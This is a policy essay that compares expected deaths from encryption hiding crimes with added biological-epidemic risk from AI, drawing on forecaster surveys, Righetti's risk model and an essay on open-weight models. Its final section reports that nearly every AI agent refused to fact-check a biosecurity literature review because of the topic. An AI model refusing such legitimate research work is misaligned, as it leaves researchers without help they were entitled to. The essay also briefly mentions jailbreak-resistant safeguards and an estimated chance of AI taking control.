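- Encryption always prevents this, and no informant, witness or unencrypted copy helps.
- Each of the 1,149 wiretaps that courts authorised in 1996 would have prevented one killing, and encryption defeats them all.

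The total is a ceiling of 9,949 deaths a year, more than three times the number killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001 (nearly 3,000).

Milder assumptions give a much lower total. If each plot occurs once a decade and each of the four shares in the police formula is one half, the two plots would cause an average of 55 deaths a year. If each of the 12 intercepts that the FBI said encryption had frustrated in 1996 also led to one death, the total would be 67. The FBI's examples are therefore compatible with dozens or thousands of deaths a year, but not millions.

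The ceiling counts only deaths, so it leaves out fraud and child abuse, where Denning and Baugh found some of the clearest cases of encryption blocking an investigation. It also leaves out the harm if encryption hid preparations for a war, or a government's biological weapons, from the NSA. That could contribute to millions of deaths, but no official told Congress how often the NSA expected to miss such a warning, so nobody can quantify the risk.

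### What the forecasters expected

The best-known estimates for AI come from a survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Each estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again assuming AI had gained one of 13 specified abilities.

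The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, rising fivefold to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar, but a forum post, *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, reports that their median not quite doubled, from 0.38 to 0.7 per cent.

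An event's expected deaths are its probability multiplied by the deaths it would cause. The definition covered epidemics that killed at least 100,000 people, so the experts' increase of 1.2 percentage points implies at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. That minimum is approximate, because an epidemic that killed fewer people also counted if it did more than $1 trillion in damage. The experts' estimate of 0.3 per cent presumably already allowed for some help from AI, so it is not the risk in a world without AI.

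The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if developers had to keep the weights of their most capable models closed and make those models resist attempts to get round their refusals, and if DNA suppliers had to screen both customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Nobody has measured that effect, and it depends partly on keeping weights closed, which some leading developers do not do.

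Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts' forecast is taken literally, it should then have risen to 1.5 per cent. Yet when Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 people, before the results of Active Site's laboratory trial were known, the median forecast was 0.3 per cent. The second group included different people and a larger share of superforecasters, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that people find a high test score more alarming when they imagine it than after a model has achieved it.

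Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, after learning that AI had made no clear difference to how many novices finished the core tasks. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise their estimate to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. They did not expect this soon, and their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat.

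The medians do not show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first round, a quarter of them gave 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 1 per cent or more, which is 200 times as high. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, those two figures correspond to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. The answers were closer together in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's figures as well as the trial results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

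### From test scores to deaths

Test scores alone cannot settle such disagreements. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers. The review mostly covers what biosecurity tests of AI measure and how far the results are from an estimate of real-world risk. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND found that many test questions no longer provide useful information about models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks.

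Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to get from test results to expected deaths for a single kind of attack, in which one to five people acting for no state or organisation start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
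- the share who could also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of people the epidemic would kill.

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people today could release a pathogen capable of causing an epidemic, and that hardly any of them want to. A release would have a 20 per cent chance of becoming an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people on average. This gives an annual chance of 0.15 per cent and about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

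Righetti then supposes trials find that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months, and helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The number of capable people rises to 981,000, and Righetti assumes that more people would also try if success were easier. The annual chance rises to about 1 per cent and expected deaths to 14,000. If AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses, expected deaths would be about 50,000. Righetti assumes for all these estimates that nobody adds safeguards in response.

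Active Site's trial did not find anything close to an extra 10 in 100, although its tasks were different and partly easier. Righetti's scenario therefore describes something a future model might do but the models of mid-2025 probably could not.

The table compares the estimates of annual risk. The surveys included, or may have included, laboratory accidents, whereas Righetti counted only attacks by individuals and very small groups.

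| Who estimated | Event | Starting estimate | With more capable AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | 0.38% | 0.7% |
| All forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues | The same | 0.3%, then 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker or tiny group, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | about 1% |
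| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The figures are not independent, so their similarity is less reassuring than it looks. Righetti helped write the 2025 survey and used its answers in the model. The reviewers, six experts and five superforecasters, read Righetti's reasoning before giving their own numbers. All five superforecasters had also taken part in the survey.

Righetti's estimates also have very wide ranges. The 90 per cent range is 146 to 35,000 expected deaths a year for today's risk, and 1,200 to 305,000 for the first AI scenario. The headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians. A government comparing average losses should use the mean, which is higher than the median because a few of the possible values are very high. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that range over several powers of ten, each mean is about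 four times the median.

The factors also reinforce each other. In Righetti's model, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if the only change were that 10 per cent of science graduates could make a virus, and below 33,000 if the only change were that one science graduate in a million tried each year. If both changes happened, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year. A laboratory trial can measure only the first change, so it could miss most of the harm if people try more often because success has become easier.

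### A hundred thousand deaths from open weights

The highest of these central estimates appears in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The essay estimates that releasing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if developers kept those weights closed and hosted models had good safeguards.

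The calculation starts from COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. It assumes that the open models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points, unless some of the deaths came from another source, such as copycat attacks. The essay suggests that an early attack with heavy news coverage could inspire others, as has happened with mass shootings.

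The survey by Williams and colleagues can be used to partly check the essay's figure of 100,000 expected deaths a year. In the scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make an influenza virus, the experts' estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic rises by 0.95 percentage points. That increase would produce 100,000 expected deaths a year if the average epidemic killed about 10.5 million people. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million, it would produce about 24,000. The essay's figure is possible but high, and it depends heavily on how deadly the epidemic is.

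One reader asked how the essay had arrived at 0.1 per cent, and thought it too low. Another argued that it was too high, because terrorists could already do far more damage with simple methods than they do, so few of them can be trying to kill as many people as possible. The essay agrees that few are, but argues that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify the 0.1 per cent probability.

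It does not conclude that people should campaign against releasing these models. It puts the chance that AI systems will take control from humans at roughly 30 per cent, and argues that open weights would reduce this larger danger by helping outside researchers study the models and making the public more aware of AI. It does recommend filtering virology out of the training data and much stricter checks on DNA orders. Its guess is that the filtering might cut the risk to a half or a third.

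### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are imaginary. Suppose encryption prevents the police from stopping attacks that kill 300 people a year, one or two at a time. Suppose also that AI adds a small chance each year of an epidemic that kills 10 million people. In the table, that chance varies by a factor of 100.

| Added chance of the epidemic each year | Expected deaths a year from AI | Expected deaths a year from encryption | Chance of at least one such epidemic in 50 years |
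| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 100 | 300 | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 300 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 300 | 5% |

Which technology does more harm on average depends on the added chance. At 0.001 per cent, in the top row, encryption does three times as much harm as AI. The two are equal at 0.003 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent, in the bottom row, AI does 33 times as much harm as encryption. Anyone who cannot tell 0.001 per cent from 0.1 per cent therefore cannot rank the two.

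In every row, AI most likely causes no epidemic over 50 years, while encryption leads to 15,000 deaths. If the epidemic does happen, in any row, it kills as many people as 33,000 years of the hidden crimes. A few years of good police records would be enough to check whether 300 deaths a year was about right, but no one could tell from 50 years without an epidemic which row was correct.

A measure that halved the added chance of an epidemic but caused 20 deaths a year by delaying medical research would be worthwhile in all three rows, since it would prevent 50 expected deaths a year in the top row and 5,000 in the bottom row. A measure that achieved the same reduction in risk but caused 1,000 deaths a year would be worthwhile only in the bottom row.

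The middle half of the answers from forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues spanned more than a factor of 100, so a range that wide is not exaggerated.

### Too few attacks to count

Sceptics can object that such estimates rest on very few past cases. Righetti cites a study that found only nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, about one every five and a half years. Righetti's estimate for today is more than 10,000 times that rate. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* recommended in 2024 that policy focus on more precise threat models and realistic, well-controlled experiments. In October 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still called the evidence on biological risk limited and contested.

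The nine deaths are weak evidence against the estimates, because the attacks mostly involved anthrax, salmonella and ricin, which do not cause pandemics. No deliberate epidemic is on record, but that is weak evidence about small probabilities. If the annual chance had been 0.15 per cent throughout, the chance of seeing no such epidemic in 50 years would have been 93 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would have been 61 per cent, and at 10 per cent a year it would have been 0.5 per cent. Fifty years without one are therefore good evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, but they cannot distinguish Righetti's estimate for today from the one for more capable AI.

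Researchers have data for some of the factors, such as deaths in natural epidemics and government counts of science graduates. The most uncertain factor is how many people would try, and better laboratory experiments would not reduce that uncertainty. Righetti cites a database that lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Rose Hadshar, whose analysis Righetti also used, compiled a separate database and concluded that about two science graduates might have switched to agents that cause epidemics. Such records may miss many cases. Public sources list about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year there intend to use it.

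### Whether experts exaggerate

People who believe that biological attacks are likely have more reason to specialise in preventing them, so a panel of specialists may overstate the danger. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports some evidence for this from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Experts in biological risk put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 3 per cent, while superforecasters put it at 0.8 per cent. For human extinction, the figures were 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent.

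The virologists also made the worst predictions of Active Site's results. Their median forecast was that 30 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 40 per cent with it. The superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 per cent, and the actual figures were about 7 and 5 per cent. But the virologists mainly overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

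The other surveys do not show that experts consistently exaggerate. In the 2025 survey, the experts' starting estimate was slightly lower than the superforecasters', and most of the experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists. An expert may overestimate novices' abilities and underestimate those of AI models, and the two errors partly cancel out. Reporting the groups separately is safer than discounting the experts' estimates by a fixed amount.

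### How much a very large loss can justify

A more basic objection is that expected deaths can justify almost any control if the imagined loss is large enough. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, almost as many as the upper bound for the worst plots the FBI described. Nobody could show that the chance was instead one in a billion, which would reduce the figure to eight.

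Freeh could have argued the same way. Suppose encryption had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of hiding a plot that killed 30 million people. That would be 3,000 expected deaths a year, which a senator might have thought a good reason for compulsory key escrow. The same method can also support rejecting a control, as it does in the essay on open weights. The essay accepts 100,000 expected deaths a year on the grounds that a still larger disaster is likely enough to justify the trade, but acknowledges that the trade would probably not make sense if people were going to handle future risks well.

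One reply is that ignoring rare disasters is also a mistake, because a government that prepared only for the kinds of disaster it had already seen would be unprepared for a new kind. Claims about such disasters should be judged by the evidence for the steps that would lead to them. The one-in-a-million figure has no steps to examine. Righetti's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but a critic can see which number in it to dispute and how much that would change the result.

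The calculation should also count only the part of the imagined loss that a control would prevent, and weigh that against the control's drawbacks. Key escrow would have prevented few of the 30 million deaths in the example, since such plotters could have avoided it. It would also have created a small risk of another disaster, in which a hostile government stole the stored keys. Screening DNA orders does more than key escrow would have done to prevent the disaster used to justify it.

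Controls on AI also have drawbacks. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in the biosecurity review, nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner finished the checking by hand. That delay mattered little, but the same refusals could slow work on a vaccine. Righetti concludes that even the more serious scenarios call for specific safeguards that preserve AI's benefits for science and medicine, and ranks today's risk from lone attackers well below other public health priorities.
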